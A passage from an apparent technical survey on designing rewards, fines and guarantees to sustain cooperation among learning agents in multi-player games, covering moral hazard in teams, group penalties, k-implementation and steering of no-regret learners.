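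Treating players alike also reduces the noise, because the planner can average its ten estimates of the same effect. If it subtracts the average payoff first, the averaged estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.5 per round, about the same as with two players. The growth in noise is therefore mainly a problem for a planner that has to learn something different about each player.

Treating players as interchangeable is a strong assumption, though. If some have higher costs than others, a single incentive will be too small for some or needlessly large for others. A compromise is to count cooperators separately for each type of player. With two types of five players each, this gives 36 combinations of counts, compared with 1024 profiles.

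### The bill for rewards and for punishments

Duong and colleagues write the cost of changing payoffs by θ in a population with j cooperators as

- jθ/a for rewards,
- (N − j)θ/b for punishments,

where a and b are the efficiencies of the two instruments. They also consider a mixed scheme that always uses the cheaper one. If both efficiencies are 1 and θ = 1, rewards for ten players cost 2.5 per round at a cooperation rate of 25%, and punishments cost 7.5. At 95%, the figures are 9.5 and 0.5. The mixed scheme never costs more than 5, which it reaches when half the players cooperate.

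Both bills grow in proportion to N, but the objective of Baumann and colleagues' planner understates the increase because it measures cost as the square root of the sum of squared incentives. If each player's expected incentive is 1, the true total is 2 for two players and 10 for ten, while the objective counts 1.4 and 3.2. The objective's benefit term does grow in proportion to N. With the step size and cost parameter of the two-player experiments, a small increase in rewards at 95% cooperation adds three times as much to the cost term as to the benefit term for two players, but only 1.3 times as much for ten. The planner would therefore limit its spending less in a larger group unless the cost parameter grew too.

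### First rewards, then punishments

In the two-player experiments, the planner started with rewards and moved to punishments as cooperation spread. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) shows that this order is best for groups with a fixed budget. In its model, random groups of n players from a large population play the public goods game, and strategies spread when they earn more than average. An institution with a budget of δ per player shares part of it equally among the cooperators in each group and uses the rest to punish the defectors equally.

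Under a fixed budget, the incentive per head depends on how many players have to share it. A single cooperator in a group of five gets the whole reward budget, while five cooperators get a fifth each. At a cooperation rate of x, rewards alone reduce the average advantage of defecting by

aδ(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)/x,

and punishments alone by

bδ(1 − xⁿ)/(1 − x).

Rewards are therefore strongest when cooperators are rare. With a medium budget, they get cooperation started, but the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Punishments are strongest when defectors are rare, so the same budget can protect full cooperation but cannot establish it among defectors.

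The best policy puts the entire budget into rewards at first, then switches to punishments once the share of cooperators reaches a threshold. If both instruments are equally efficient, the threshold is 50%, regardless of the budget and the multiplier. If punishment is more efficient, the institution should switch earlier. Chen and colleagues illustrate the logic with an example from Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs contributions from only 5% of the population can print the contributors' names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95% would make little sense.

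The formulas also show how much the switch saves. In an example with n = 5, r = 2, c = 1 and equal efficiencies, the advantage of defecting is 0.6, and rewards alone or punishments alone need a budget of more than 0.6 per player to reach full cooperation from any starting point. The switching policy needs about 0.31. For groups of ten with the same c and r, the budgets are 0.8 and 0.4, still a saving of about half.

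Costs over time differ much more. Chen and colleagues measured the cost of restoring full cooperation after one player defected. Rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as punishments or the switching policy, and this ratio grew in proportion to population size. The switching policy was the cheapest way to establish cooperation among defectors.

The policy also worked on a grid of 10,000 players who interacted only with their neighbours. With a budget of 0.22 per player, rewards alone produced scattered clusters of cooperators, while the switching policy led to full cooperation. The policy did better when the institution reacted to local cooperation rates than to the population average. Charging every player an equal fee to fund the budget left the dynamics unchanged, because the fee did not make defection more or less attractive.

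### Later work on cost

In the model of Duong and colleagues, keeping cooperation going with rewards is expensive because the institution must pay every cooperator. At each step, one player may copy another. If players reliably copy whoever earns more, and the incentive is large enough for cooperators to earn more than defectors, a single defector among N − 1 cooperators survives for N²/(N − 1) steps on average, or about N. If each reward or punishment costs the institution θ per step, rewarding all the cooperators during this time costs N²θ on average, while punishing the defector costs N²θ/(N − 1). For ten players, the totals are 100θ and about 11θ; for a hundred, they are 10,000θ and about 101θ.

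A smaller incentive can cost more in total than a larger one. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players who respond strongly to payoffs, the total cost rose, fell, and then rose again as the incentive θ increased. Duong and colleagues suggest that the cost fell because many players switched to cooperation.

These results don't transfer directly to Baumann and colleagues' learners, which follow their own gradients instead of copying each other. A gradient learner changes its action based on how the change would affect its own payoff, whereas an imitator compares its payoff with another player's in the same round. In the ten-player test, a defector always earns 4/3 more than a cooperator in the same round, but a player gains only 1 by switching from cooperation to defection. A fine of 1.1 would therefore work on gradient learners but not on a group of ten imitators. In a large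 population that plays in small groups, the two kinds of learner need nearly the same fine. They still learn at different speeds, so the order of rewards and punishments is more likely to carry over than the total costs.

How the players meet affects the bill as well. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, study populations in which every player plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with every other. If a share p of an incentive u takes the form of rewards and the rest takes the form of punishments, the cost is

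n(n − 1)u[px + (1 − p)(1 − x)].

The factor n(n − 1) is 2 for two players and 90 for ten, so the total cost grows with the number of encounters. The analysis keeps the mix p fixed and calculates how u should change with the cooperation rate to minimise that cost.

When players misjudge each other's payoffs, the incentive needed to increase cooperation can fall, especially if cooperation is already common. In one example, cooperators underestimate defectors' payoffs by 50% and defectors underestimate cooperators' payoffs by 10%. The incentive needed is then 1.12 when almost nobody cooperates and 0.65 when almost everybody does, compared with 1 throughout if nobody makes errors. When most players cooperate, defectors earn a lot from them, and underestimating these earnings makes defection less tempting. A defector who meets another defector receives a fine, and underestimating that fine weakens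 the deterrent.

The case for punishment also depends on what counts as a cost. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes the incentives in the players' payoffs and subtracts the institution's spending, whereas the planner's social welfare leaves incentives out. When incentives are counted this way, a reward mostly transfers payoff from the institution to the cooperator, while a punishment is a loss for both the institution and the defector. The incentive that maximised this welfare often differed from the cheapest one that achieved a given rate of cooperation, and it was either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the advantage of defecting.

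Rewards almost always led to higher welfare than punishment in this comparison. If both instruments are equally efficient, rewards do better in a population of ten whenever each unit of spending changes the recipient's payoff by at least 0.13. For a hundred players the threshold is 0.09. The best level of punishment was often zero, and Nguyen and colleagues used a benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost to find a case where it was not. But they count only the periods when cooperators and defectors coexist, and half of these periods begin with a single cooperator among defectors, when punishment is most expensive. Their measure does not reflect how little punishment costs once almost everyone cooperates.

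## When the planner cannot tell who defected

The rewards and punishments discussed so far go to individual players, so the planner has to know what each of them did. But in many groups the planner would see only the joint result. For example, a regulator can measure the pollution in a river without knowing which farms it came from.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can work out the other's action from social welfare. Welfare is 6, 4 or 2, so a cooperator who sees a total of 4 knows that the partner defected. In the ten-player version, welfare is 10 + 2K, where K is the number of cooperators. A total of 28 means that one player defected, but the nine cooperators cannot tell which of the others it was, and an outside planner cannot rule out any of the ten.

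### Why sharing the output is not enough

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Moral hazard here means that people have reason to hold back effort that nobody can observe. Border (2004), in lecture notes of the same title, gives a complete proof of Holmström's theorem from these premises:

1. A team has n > 1 members. Member i chooses an effort aᵢ at a private cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.
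2. The team's output Y rises with everyone's effort, at a constant or diminishing rate.
3. Members care only about their pay minus their cost of effort.
4. Only total output is observable, so member i's pay can depend on nothing else. It is some function sᵢ(Y).
5. The members share the whole output, so the sum of all sᵢ(Y) equals Y, whatever Y turns out to be.
6. The efforts that maximise the surplus, Y − Σvᵢ(aᵢ), are above zero for every member, and the surplus is positive.

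The theorem states that no sharing rule makes these efforts a Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose output falls short of the best level by a small amount ε. Any member could have caused this by working a little less, and would have saved about ε in effort, because at the best level the last unit of effort costs as much as it produces. Since nobody knows who shirked, deterring every member requires cutting the pay of each of the n members by about ε, or nε in total. But the members must share all the output, so their total pay can fall by only ε.

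The loss can be large. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to output and an effort of a costs a²/2. The best effort is 1 per member, which gives a surplus of 0.5 each. If a team of n shares output equally, each member keeps only 1/n of what they add, so they reduce their effort to 1/n. This leaves a surplus of 0.375 each in a team of two and 0.095 each in a team of ten.

The same reasoning applies to the public goods game, where players either contribute c or don't. For full contribution to be an equilibrium, every player's share must fall by at least c when one contribution is missing. These losses total at least Nc, but the pool shrinks by only rc. No division of the pool, equal or unequal, can make full contribution an equilibrium when r is below N, which is exactly when the game is a social dilemma. A revenue-neutral planner that sees only totals has the same problem, because it cannot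 make all ten players poorer at once. The revenue-neutral planner of 2018 could take from the defector because it knew which player had defected.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language-model agents respond to their share of the output as Holmström's reasoning predicts. An agent could either earn 0.35 or pay to look up a hidden hazard that threatened its partner's decision. Looking it up led to a team success worth 1, of which the agent received a set share. Helping therefore increased the agent's payoff only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the cost of the lookup. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this boundary and always helped when it was just above. Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping reduced its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. The boundary therefore describes agents that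 maximise their own payoff, and not all of these agents did.

### Withholding the shares

Holmström's remedy is to drop the fifth premise. In Border's version, each member receives slightly more than the cost of their best effort if output reaches the target, and nothing otherwise. In the ten-member example, the target is 10 and the best effort costs 0.5, so each member could receive 0.6. Anyone who shirks loses 0.6 and saves at most 0.5. The members receive 6 in total, and someone outside the team must take the remaining 4, or the entire output if the team misses the target.

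The theorem and the remedy both assume that members care only about average payoffs. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) shows that the remedy can fail if members dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, as he calls it, punishes all members but one when output is low, and may then be enough with a balanced budget. Gradient learners follow their average payoff, so the added risk would not deter them.

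Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applies Holmström's idea to farms that drain into the same stream; the journal version followed in 1988. The regulator measures the total pollution L and compares it with a target L\*. Farm i pays

- tᵢ(L − L\*) + Fᵢ if pollution exceeds the target,
- tᵢ(L − L\*) otherwise, which is a subsidy when L is below L\*.

Every farm pays for the group's whole excess pollution, so the cost of additional pollution isn't split among them. The regulator can use the proportional charge t, the fixed penalty F or both. With the charge alone, t should equal the farm's cost of a little more abatement divided by the resulting expected fall in pollution. With the penalty alone, F should equal that same cost divided by the resulting increase in the probability of meeting the target.

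The scheme lets farmers choose the cheapest way to reduce pollution, and nobody has to inspect farms. But the regulator needs to know each farm's costs and how its runoff affects the stream. Subsidies can also far exceed the benefit of cleaner water, because each farm gets credit for the entire reduction.

### Group penalties for learning agents

Both forms carry over to the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating. Suppose the planner fines everyone 3 unless all ten cooperate. A player's cooperation then prevents the fine only if the other nine all cooperate. When each cooperates with probability 0.25, as at the start of training, this happens about four times in a million. The fine therefore adds only 0.00001 to the average payoff from cooperating, and the players learn to defect almost as if there were no fine. To outweigh the gain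 from defecting at this stage, the fine would have to exceed 262,000, compared with 4 for two players.

With ten players, the group fine starts to work only when cooperation is already common. A fine of 3 makes cooperation worthwhile once each player cooperates more than 89% of the time, compared with 33% for two players. Even at 95% cooperation, all ten players pay the fine in 40% of rounds, while two players would pay it in 10%.

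The proportional charge doesn't have the problem at the start. If everyone pays 1.1 for each defector in the group, a player saves 1.1 by cooperating, whatever the others do. The table compares the two group penalties with an individual fine, which requires knowing who defected.

| Ten players | Each defector pays 1.1 | Everyone pays 1.1 per defector | Everyone pays 3 unless all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
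| Saved by cooperating, at 25% cooperation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.00001 |
| Saved by cooperating, at 95% cooperation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Total fines per round, at 25% cooperation | 8.25 | 82.5 | 30 |
| Total fines per round, at 95% cooperation | 0.55 | 5.5 | 12 |

In a group of ten players, the look-ahead planner would probably never discover the all-or-nothing fine. With the step size and cost parameter of the 2018 experiments, a small increase in this fine at 25% cooperation has a benefit of 0.00000003 in the planner's objective and a cost of 0.0006. With two players, the benefit is 0.00035 and the cost is 0.00027, so the planner would raise the fine. For the proportional charge, the benefit exceeds the cost even with ten players (0.0070 against 0.0047).

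The planner can partly offset the high total of the proportional charge by paying every player a fixed rebate equal to the average charge. The rebate leaves incentives unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on what happens in that round. The budget then balances on average but not in every round, so Holmström's theorem does not rule out this scheme.

The charge also makes learning noisier, because it increases the effect of another player's choice on a player's payoff from 1/3 to 1.43. A learner that estimates the effect of its own action from experience therefore needs about 18 times as many rounds for the same precision. The planner already faced this kind of noise when it estimated welfare, and a group charge passes it on to the players.

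The problem is worse when chance also affects the result, as weather affects pollution. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, treat the problem like a statistical test, in which the employer infers from joint output whether the team worked. They find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones. If members' results vary independently, one shirker is harder to detect in a larger team.

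### Learning what to pay from results alone

Recent work has started to train planners that never see the players' actions. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a neural network to write contracts for two-player games with up to 16 actions per player. Payments depend only on the outcome, and each game has two to ten possible outcomes. A second network, trained in advance, predicts the equilibrium that the players would reach under each contract, and the first network learns from these predictions.

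According to these predictions, the contracts raised the average payoff of the principal, the party that pays, by 0.25 or 0.33, depending on the type of equilibrium. When calculated with an exact solver, the gains were only 0.05 and 0.20, and 48% and 25% of the contracts left the principal worse off than no contract. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the first network may have exploited errors in the second. A planner that relies on a learned model of the players could go wrong in the same way. Computation also grows with the number of action profiles, which limits the method to few players.

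A planner without a model has to try out payments, and how quickly it learns depends heavily on their form. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) studies a principal that can attach any payment, up to a limit, to each of m outcomes. In the worst case, its total loss over T rounds, compared with the best contract, grows in proportion to T^(m/(m+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average loss per round then takes about 2^(m+1) times as many rounds. This is a factor of 8 for two outcomes and 4,096 for eleven, the number of possible totals in the ten-player game.

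For linear contracts, which pay a fixed fraction of the result, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives bounds in which the factor is 8, regardless of the number of outcomes. This factor is relative to the best linear contract, which may be worse than the best contract overall. These results concern a principal that deals with one agent at a time, so they don't cover ten players who respond to each other. But they favour the proportional charge, for which the planner has only one number to learn.

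A developer who trains all the agents has an easier task. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine language-model agents on their joint reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Every agent learned from the full group reward. Paying each agent that much in money would exceed the budget, but training rewards require no money. The agents were also copies of one model with a common goal, so they faced no social dilemma. A planner that pays other people's agents has to fund the rewards and cannot assume that the agents share a goal.

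### Objections to group penalties

Group penalties also punish players who cooperated. Under the all-or-nothing fine, a player who always cooperates still pays in 37% of rounds if the other nine each cooperate 95% of the time. Individual monitoring does not always avoid this problem. As Rauh (2018) points out, an employer who observes each worker's output, but not their effort, also punishes workers who had bad luck. For learning agents, a fine that they cannot influence adds noise but does not change the average direction of learning. However, agents that can leave may do so, as Segerson points out about farmers, who cannot refuse a tax but can give up farming.

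One way to spare the innocent is to keep the penalty as a threat. Segerson and Wu (2006) study the threat of a tax on total pollution. Whether the cheapest way of reducing pollution is the only equilibrium depends on the design of the tax and on whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (2020) describes a similar threat among learning agents that share a set of options and get nothing when they choose the same one. If one agent disrupts their communication, the others cannot identify the culprit. They respond by crowding the best options, which lowers everyone's average reward, including the culprit's, below what honest play would have earned.

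The party that collects the withheld shares also gains when the team fails. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) argues that this can undermine the scheme's credibility, and that it may explain why direct supervision is more common despite its higher cost. In the ten-member example, the collector keeps 4 if the team reaches its target. If one member reduces effort from 1 to 0.9, output is 9.9 and the collector keeps all of it. The collector could persuade that member to reduce effort with a bribe of slightly more than 0.5.

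The planner of Baumann and colleagues doesn't profit from fines, but this protects the players only if whoever runs it doesn't keep the money.

Collusion among the members is less clearly harmful. Under the charge of 1.1 per defector, the ten players together save 11 whenever one of them switches to cooperation, so players who act as a group have even more reason to cooperate. Farms that collude under Segerson's scheme may reduce pollution too much, because every farm collects the subsidy for each reduction. With a bonus pool of fixed size, members gain by agreeing to shirk, because the pool is the same size whether they work or not.

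## When cooperation pays only if enough others cooperate

In the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the others do, so a fine of slightly more than 1 makes cooperating the better choice for every player. In some joint projects, the best choice depends on what the others do. For example, a flood wall protects nobody until every landowner along the river has built a section. Incentives then have to address players' doubts about whether the others will cooperate, as well as the temptation to free-ride.

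### A Stag Hunt for ten

Suppose each of ten players can join a project or stay out. Joining costs 1. If all ten join, each receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If anyone stays out, the project fails and everyone who joined loses 1. Staying out always earns 0.

This game has two equilibria in which no player randomises. In one, everybody joins and the group earns 20, and a player who drops out gives up 2. In the other, nobody joins and the group earns nothing, but a player who joins alone loses 1.

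When each of the others joins with probability x, joining beats staying out by

3x⁹ − 1

on average. The all-or-nothing fine of 3 gave the Prisoner's Dilemma the same structure, so the thresholds are the same too: joining pays only if x exceeds 88.5%, compared with a third for two players. For a hundred players, the threshold is 98.9%. Ten learners who start at 25% therefore learn to stay out.

The look-ahead planner also fails here, and more seriously, because it evaluates each player's move separately. In the group Stag Hunt, one more player joining changes expected welfare by 30x⁹ − 1, which is negative below a joining rate of 68.5%. A planner that starts with ten players at 25% would therefore learn to pay them to stay out. With two players the change is 6x − 1, or +0.5 at 25%, so the planner would encourage joining. With ten players, the entire benefit comes from all of them moving together,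 which the planner's rule leaves out.

A planner for such a game needs to know which outcome it is aiming for. It can then make joining the only sensible choice in at least two ways.

### Paying players in sequence

The planner can put the players in an order and pay each one enough to join even if only the players before it join. The first player must be willing to join alone, so it needs slightly more than 1. The second through ninth players each need the same, because two to nine joiners achieve no more than one does. The tenth needs no payment, since joining nine others earns it 2. The total is slightly more than 9 per round.

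The players are identical, but one gets no payment. Equal payments would have to exceed 1 each, or 10 in total. Otherwise, a lone joiner would still lose and "nobody joins" would remain an equilibrium.

Unequal pay saves much more if the benefit grows gradually. Suppose each joiner receives 0.3 for every player who joins, so that each again receives 3 if everyone joins. The first player then needs a payment of 0.7, the second 0.4 and the third 0.1, and the remaining seven will join without payment. This costs about 1.2 per round, compared with 7 for equal payments. Paying the first player to join makes joining more attractive to everyone after it, so paying the later players as if they were alone would be wasteful.

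The argument relies on players who can work out what those before them will do. Gradient learners cannot do this, but they can reach the same outcome more slowly. In the all-or-nothing project, suppose nine players receive 1.5 each for joining and all ten start with a 25% chance of joining. With a step size of 0.01, the nine take roughly 3,000 learning steps to pass 88.5%. Meanwhile, the tenth learns that joining loses money, so its joining rate falls to about 4% by that point and starts to rise only afterwards.

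### A guarantee that costs nothing if it works

The planner can instead promise to compensate anyone who joins when too few others do. If the players trust the promise, nobody has a reason to stay out, so everybody joins and the planner pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz examine the limits of this idea in *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in 2004). They consider an outsider who can influence a game only by committing to payments of zero or more that depend on the players' observed actions. The outsider cannot change the rules, forbid any strategy or fine anyone. The analysis assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, not that they are in equilibrium. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

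A promise is a k-implementation of an outcome if it leaves the players no other undominated choice and the outsider then pays at most k in total. In a finite game where every player has at least two strategies, the lowest possible k for an outcome z is

k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ its part in the desired outcome and z₋ᵢ everyone else's. The price is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, so an outcome has a zero-implementation if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Getting everyone to join in the group Stag Hunt costs nothing, while getting full cooperation in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma costs 10 per round, since each player would gain 1 by defecting.

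In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone gets 6 on the fast server or 4 on the slow one, and if both choose the same server, each gets half that server's payoff. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both use the fast server and the second agent 10 if both use the slow one. The fast server is then the first agent's dominant strategy and the slow server is the second's, so they choose different servers and the outsider pays nothing.

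### What the guarantee costs when players explore

Learning agents often keep trying the other action now and then, and each such trial can trigger the guarantee. If a joiner receives 1 whenever the project fails, and each of N players joins with probability x, the average cost is

Nx(1 − xᴺ⁻¹).

The table compares this with payments in sequence, setting each payment at exactly 1.

| Each player joins | Guarantee, two players | Guarantee, ten players | Sequence, ten players |
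|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 0.38 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.86 | 8.9 |
| always | 0 | 0 | 9 |

With two players, the guarantee costs almost nothing even if players explore 5% of the time. With ten, it costs 3.5 per round, because any of the ten may stay out, and each one who does leaves up to nine others who must be compensated. For small exploration rates, the cost with N players is about N(N − 1) times the rate, so it is 45 times as high for ten players as for two. The guarantee is still cheaper than paying in sequence once players join more than 77% of the time.

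A compensation of exactly 1 also gives learners very little reason to change. A player who joins in vain then earns 0, the same as one who stays out, so joining is better by only 2x⁹, where x is the joining rate. At a rate of 25%, that is 0.000008. Players who never use dominated strategies would join at once, but gradient learners would hardly move. Raising the compensation to 1.5 makes joining better by at least 0.5 for each of the ten players from the start, but it also raises the guarantee's costs in the table by half.

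### Steering learners whose method is unknown

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, turned the guarantee into a method for learning agents. Their planner, which they call a mediator, knows the game but not how the players learn. The method assumes only that the players are no-regret learners, meaning that each player's regret per round approaches zero over time. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned than the player did. Many standard algorithms are no-regret, with total regret growing like the square root of T.

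The planner picks a target equilibrium and wants two things as T grows: average play should approach the target, and the average payment should approach zero. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In a game where everyone moves once and at the same time, a player who takes the target action receives

- a small bonus α in every round,
- a further 1 if at least one other player does not take the target action.

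The second payment is the guarantee of Monderer and Tennenholtz. The bonus removes the remaining indifference, so the target action is better by at least α whatever the others do. The theorem sets α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T, n is the number of players and R(T) bounds each player's regret. If T is large enough that α ≤ 1, the average payment to each player and the distance from the target are both at most 2√ε.

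For R(T) = √T, this bound equals 4√n/T^(1/4). Playing 16 times as many rounds halves the bound on the average payment, although the total payment may still grow eightfold. Keeping the bound constant requires T to grow with n², so ten players need 25 times as many rounds as two. A bound of 0.1 requires about 10 million rounds for two players and 256 million for ten. These are worst-case guarantees, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants.

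The theorem doesn't cover players who keep exploring at a fixed rate. If a player stays out in 5% of rounds forever, their regret grows in proportion to T, so ε never shrinks and the planner keeps paying compensation.

### Where steering is impossible

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no fixed total budget is enough for every game and every kind of no-regret learner, however patient the planner is. Their proof uses two players who stay at the worse of two equilibria as long as it remains an equilibrium under the payments. Otherwise, they choose an outcome that costs the planner more than 0.5. A budget of B can cover such outcomes at most 2B times, after which the players remain at the worse equilibrium with little regret.

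The impossibility result covers every learner with low regret, including ones that behave quite perversely. It is consistent with the Stag Hunt of Baumann and colleagues, in which two players went on cooperating after the planner stopped. Those players climbed their own payoff gradient, and such learners stay at a good equilibrium once they are near it.

Another limit concerns group size and arises in games with several moves if the planner sees only the moves that players actually make. Zhang and colleagues use a version of the Stag Hunt in which one of n + 1 equally likely cases occurs, and the players don't know which. In n of these cases, only one player moves, earning 0.5 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag. In the remaining case, the players move one after another from a random starting point. The game ends as soon as someone chooses hare, and everyone earns nothing, but if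 all choose stag, everyone earns 1.

Suppose everyone currently hunts hare. The planner would like to compensate a player who chooses stag in vain, but in the group case it can see this happen only if that player moves first. With ten players, the chance of this is 1 in 110, whereas each player has a 1 in 11 chance of moving alone. The compensation would therefore have to exceed 5, or n/2 for n players, to outweigh the payoff from hunting hare. Paying players for choosing stag when they move alone would also work, but the planner would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag.

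So for any fixed cap on individual payments, some groups are too large to steer in this game. Steering is possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds. Players who follow the target then receive a large compensation when someone else deviates from it, and a small bonus when everyone follows it. The average payment still falls to zero, but the bound shrinks more slowly, like 1/T^(1/8).

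The third limit applies to equilibria in which players randomise. Payments that vanish on average cannot always lead players to these equilibria, but the planner can do so by also recommending an action to each player.

### Steering without knowing the payoffs

The 2023 planner had to know every player's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) required the planner to know less in advance, for agents whose next learning step depends only on the current situation. It left the question of budget limits for the planner to future work.

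Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, showed that a planner can discover the payoffs of no-regret learners by paying them. Raising the payment for an action until the agent takes it can fail, because the agent's behaviour also reflects earlier payments. The planner instead repeatedly chooses payments that minimise the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to maximise it. On average, the payments come to cancel the payoff differences between the agent's actions, which reveals their size.

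The number of rounds this takes is polynomial in M, the number of action profiles, but M doubles with every additional player who has two actions. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the dependence from M⁵ to n³M. This makes games with ten players far more manageable but doesn't help with a hundred.

Their planner learns the payoffs, works out the best equilibrium and steers the players towards it at the same time, seeing only the outcome of each round. This answers a question that the 2023 paper had left open. On average over 20 runs of a two-player Stag Hunt, the players began following the planner's recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations took much longer to improve. Their other test, a simplified poker game, also had two players. The method assumes that each player learns separately for every signal the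 planner sends. Relaxing this assumption is, in their view, an important direction for further work.

In a very large population, a planner can track how many agents take each action instead of what each agent does. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) takes this approach for mean-field games, models of many interchangeable agents in which each agent's payoff depends on the distribution of behaviour in the population. The planner starts without knowing the game and steers the population towards the desired behaviour. Its extra spending per round, compared with a planner that simply pays enough to make the target an equilibrium, shrinks towards zero. The baseline payments don't vanish if the target is not already an equilibrium. The agents must also have low regret over every stretch of time, which is stricter than low regret overall.

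### Concentrating a limited capacity to punish

A planner with too little capacity to punish everyone can create a coordination problem where there was none. Suppose that in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains 1 by defecting, the planner can fine only one player per round, by 3, and picks a defector at random. If all ten defect, each faces an average fine of 0.3, so defecting is still better. If only one player defects, that player is certain to be fined 3, so cooperating is better. Universal defection and universal cooperation are therefore both equilibria, and learners reach universal cooperation only if their initial cooperation rate is above about 71%.

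The planner can remove the bad equilibrium by announcing an order and fining only the first player in that order who defects. Player 1 is then certain to be fined for defecting, so player 1 cooperates. Player 2 knows this and expects to be fined for defecting, so player 2 cooperates too, and the same reasoning continues to player 10. One fine of 3 deters all ten players, and the planner never has to impose it.

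The order first helps the learners at the top. The table shows the average fine for defecting, which must exceed 1 to deter defection.

| Others cooperate | Random defector | First in the order | Last in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 0.40 | 3 | 0.00001 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 3 | 1.9 |

At 25%, random fines deter nobody, but the ordered fine deters the first player. It also deters the second once the first cooperates more than a third of the time. The last player is fined for defecting only if all nine others cooperate, so it keeps learning to defect until they do. If the list is long, it could take a long time for everyone to learn to cooperate. The order must stay the same while the players learn, because drawing a new order every round would be the same as fining a random defector.

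Once cooperation is common, both methods deter everyone, but random fines spread the risk more evenly. A planner could therefore use a fixed order to establish cooperation and then switch to random fines.

### When incentives can stop

As in the two-player games, rewards and fines can stop only if the desired outcome is an equilibrium without them. In the group Stag Hunt, everyone joining is such an equilibrium, but the players must also be close enough to it when the incentives end. Two players can reach it without further incentives once each joins more than a third of the time, while in a group of ten, each must join more than 88.5% of the time.

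The decision to stop paying agents to cooperate should depend on their current behaviour, because a good average, even over a million rounds, is not enough. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) points out that no-regret guarantees usually concern average play, and that strategies may keep changing from round to round even when the average settles.

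Exploration also limits the withdrawal of incentives. If each of ten players explores by staying out 12% of the time, a player does better by staying out even when everyone joins the rest of the time, so cooperation will break down without incentives. With a hundred players, exploring little more than 1% of the time is enough to cause this.

New players can have the same effect. Suppose nine experienced players each join 95% of the time, and a beginner who joins 25% of the time replaces the tenth. The beginner gains 0.89 on average by joining, so it learns to join long before the others have changed much, because they change slowly at 95%. If two beginners replace two experienced players at once, each beginner loses 0.5 on average by joining and each experienced player loses 0.87, so all ten begin to join less often.

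A planner that expects turnover could stop its regular payments but still guarantee slightly more than 1 to any agent that joins when too few others do. Beginners would then gain by joining from their first round, and the planner would pay only when somebody stayed out.

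## Incentive functions trained in larger games: one designer or every agent

In most of the games so far, a player makes one choice per round, and a single fine or reward can be enough to change it. In longer games such as the Coin Game, an incentive function has to assign values to many moves in many situations. A neural network can represent such a function, and either a planner or the agents themselves can train it.

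In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method from 2020, Yang and colleagues gave each agent its own incentive function for rewarding the others. In MetaGrad, a method from December 2021, Yang and colleagues gave a planner one incentive function for the whole group. Both systems learn in the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of having one planner set the incentives instead of every agent.

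### Learning from an update that has already happened

The 2018 planner predicts the players' next learning step and sets its incentives before they take it. LIO and MetaGrad wait for the step. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agents play an episode and receive incentives from the current incentive function.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its total reward.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
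4. The owner of the incentive function works out how different incentives in step 1 would have changed the updates, and how this would have changed the result of step 3. It then adjusts the function.

Write φ for the parameters of the incentive function and η for the agents' step size. Agent j's update in step 2 is

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + η Σₜ ∇ⱼ log πⱼ(aⱼₜ) · Gⱼₜ(φ),

where aⱼₜ is the action it took at time t and Gⱼₜ is the reward it collected from then until the end of the episode. The incentives are part of this reward, so the new policy θ̂ⱼ depends on φ. If J is whatever the owner wants to maximise, its gradient follows from the chain rule:

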